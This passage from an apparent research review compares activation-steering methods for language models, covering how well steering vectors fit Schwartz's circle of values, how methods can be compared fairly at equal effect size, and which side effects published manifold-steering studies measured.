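Steering one trait can reasonably change others. Someone who values achievement more may also value power more, so a model steered towards achievement might change in the same way. *Steering Geometry* tests whether such changes follow Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which arranges human values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite.

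The team used 20 values spaced 18° apart on a circle. For each value, they built a vector from the average shift in activations that a steering method produces. They then checked whether the similarities between vectors matched the angles between the values. They also steered towards each value and tested the model on the other 19, which gives 380 pairs.

The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in how often each model chose answers that fit the target value, and the rank correlation with Schwartz's circle. Both models are base versions.

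| Method | Gain, Qwen3.5 9B | Match with circle, Qwen | Gain, Llama 3.1 8B | Match with circle, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 11.7 | 0.46 | 17.6 | 0.50 |
| Spherical Steering | 9.4 | 0.40 | 17.6 | 0.49 |
| ODESteer | 9.7 | 0.27 | 6.6 | 0.31 |
| Vector optimised for its effect on answers | 9.6 | 0.11 | 6.0 | −0.05 |

Ordinary addition did at least as well as the two curved methods on both models. However, ODESteer pushes each activation differently, and averaging the shifts over many prompts discards those differences. This probably makes the circle test unfair to ODESteer, though it doesn't affect the gains.

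Methods whose vectors matched the circle also tended to change other values in the way the theory predicts. The optimised vector steered Qwen towards the target value about as well as the curved methods did, but measuring the other values showed that its effects on them were less predictable.

The transfer scores measure the pattern of these changes, not their total size. Before computing the scores, the team subtracts the average effect of steering towards each value and the average change in each value tested. If steering towards achievement raised every other value by five points, the subtraction would remove the whole effect. The scores also count an increase in compatible values as a success, although it is a side effect for someone who wants a model to care more about achievement but not more about dominance.

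### Comparing methods at equal effect

Suppose method A improves the target by 10 points and lowers general ability by 1 point, while method B improves the target by 40 points and lowers general ability by 5. Method A loses less ability per point gained, but it may still be the worse method, because the ranking depends on how the loss grows with steering strength, which neither result shows.

In the table, the effect on the target is proportional to steering strength, while side effects are either proportional to strength or grow with its square.

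| How the cost grows | A, 10-point gain | B, 10-point gain | A, 40-point gain | B, 40-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to strength | 1 | 1.25 | 4 | 5 |
| With the square of strength | 1 | 0.3 | 16 | 5 |

Both rows are consistent with the original measurements, but method A is better in the first and method B is better in the second. The second pattern is plausible if weak steering barely affects the model and strong steering disrupts it. To find out which pattern holds, researchers have to vary the strength of both methods and compare their side effects at the same gain.

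Siu and colleagues chose one setting for each method and divided its effectiveness by its entanglement, their measure of side effects. A method with 4% effectiveness and 0.5% entanglement therefore gets the same ratio, 8, as one with 80% effectiveness and 10% entanglement. One method had ratios above 7 for reducing bias in two models, although even successful bias steering was less than 20% effective.

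The ratio is misleading when steering has the opposite of its intended effect. If effectiveness is −10%, entanglement of 5% gives a ratio of −2 and entanglement of 10% gives −1, so the method with more side effects appears better. Several of the published ratios are negative.

Researchers have used three fairer designs. Wang and colleagues compared FishBack with other methods after each had raised the target verb form's share of the probability to the same level. Abdullaev and colleagues set a limit on perplexity and looked for the largest effect within it, though this controls only the side effects that perplexity measures. Yang and colleagues used the most informative design, plotting side effects against the strength of the concept over a range of settings. Prompting has no adjustable strength in their study, so it appears as a single point.

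### What the manifold-steering studies measured

None of the five main studies that steer along fitted curves or in curved coordinates reports a test of general ability. *PersonaManifold* states in its introduction that activation steering "preserves the model's general capabilities", but doesn't test this for its own method. By contrast, Vu and Nguyen tested general ability when rotating activations, and Abdullaev and colleagues did so with their kernel method.

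Long conversations have also received little attention. Three of the five studies measured only the next token in language models. *PersonaManifold* generated at least 20 turns of dialogue at each point on a path, but its coherence score doesn't account for the order of the replies, so it can't show whether a character weakens as the conversation goes on. Comparing early turns with late ones would test this.

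In the table, "equal effect" means that the researchers compared side effects after both methods had changed the target by the same amount.

| Measure | Wurgaft and colleagues | Sarfati and colleagues | Oozeer and colleagues | Raval and colleagues | *PersonaManifold* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage to unrelated tokens | Yes, as one category | No | Most likely token only | No | No |
| Distance from natural outputs | Output energy | No | Output energy | No | Activations only |
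| Drift in a second coordinate | Plots only | Plots of the spread | No | No | No |
| Fluency or perplexity | No | No | No | No | Coherence and human ratings |
| General ability | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ratings by another model | No | No | No | Target trait only | Persona and trait scores |
| Changes in other traits or values | No | No | No | No | Five traits, as progress towards the target |
| Longest output tested | One token | One token | One token | One reply | At least 20 turns |
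| Equal effect | At the ends of the path | At a mean of 500 | Spline and straight line, at the ends | No | At the ends of the path |
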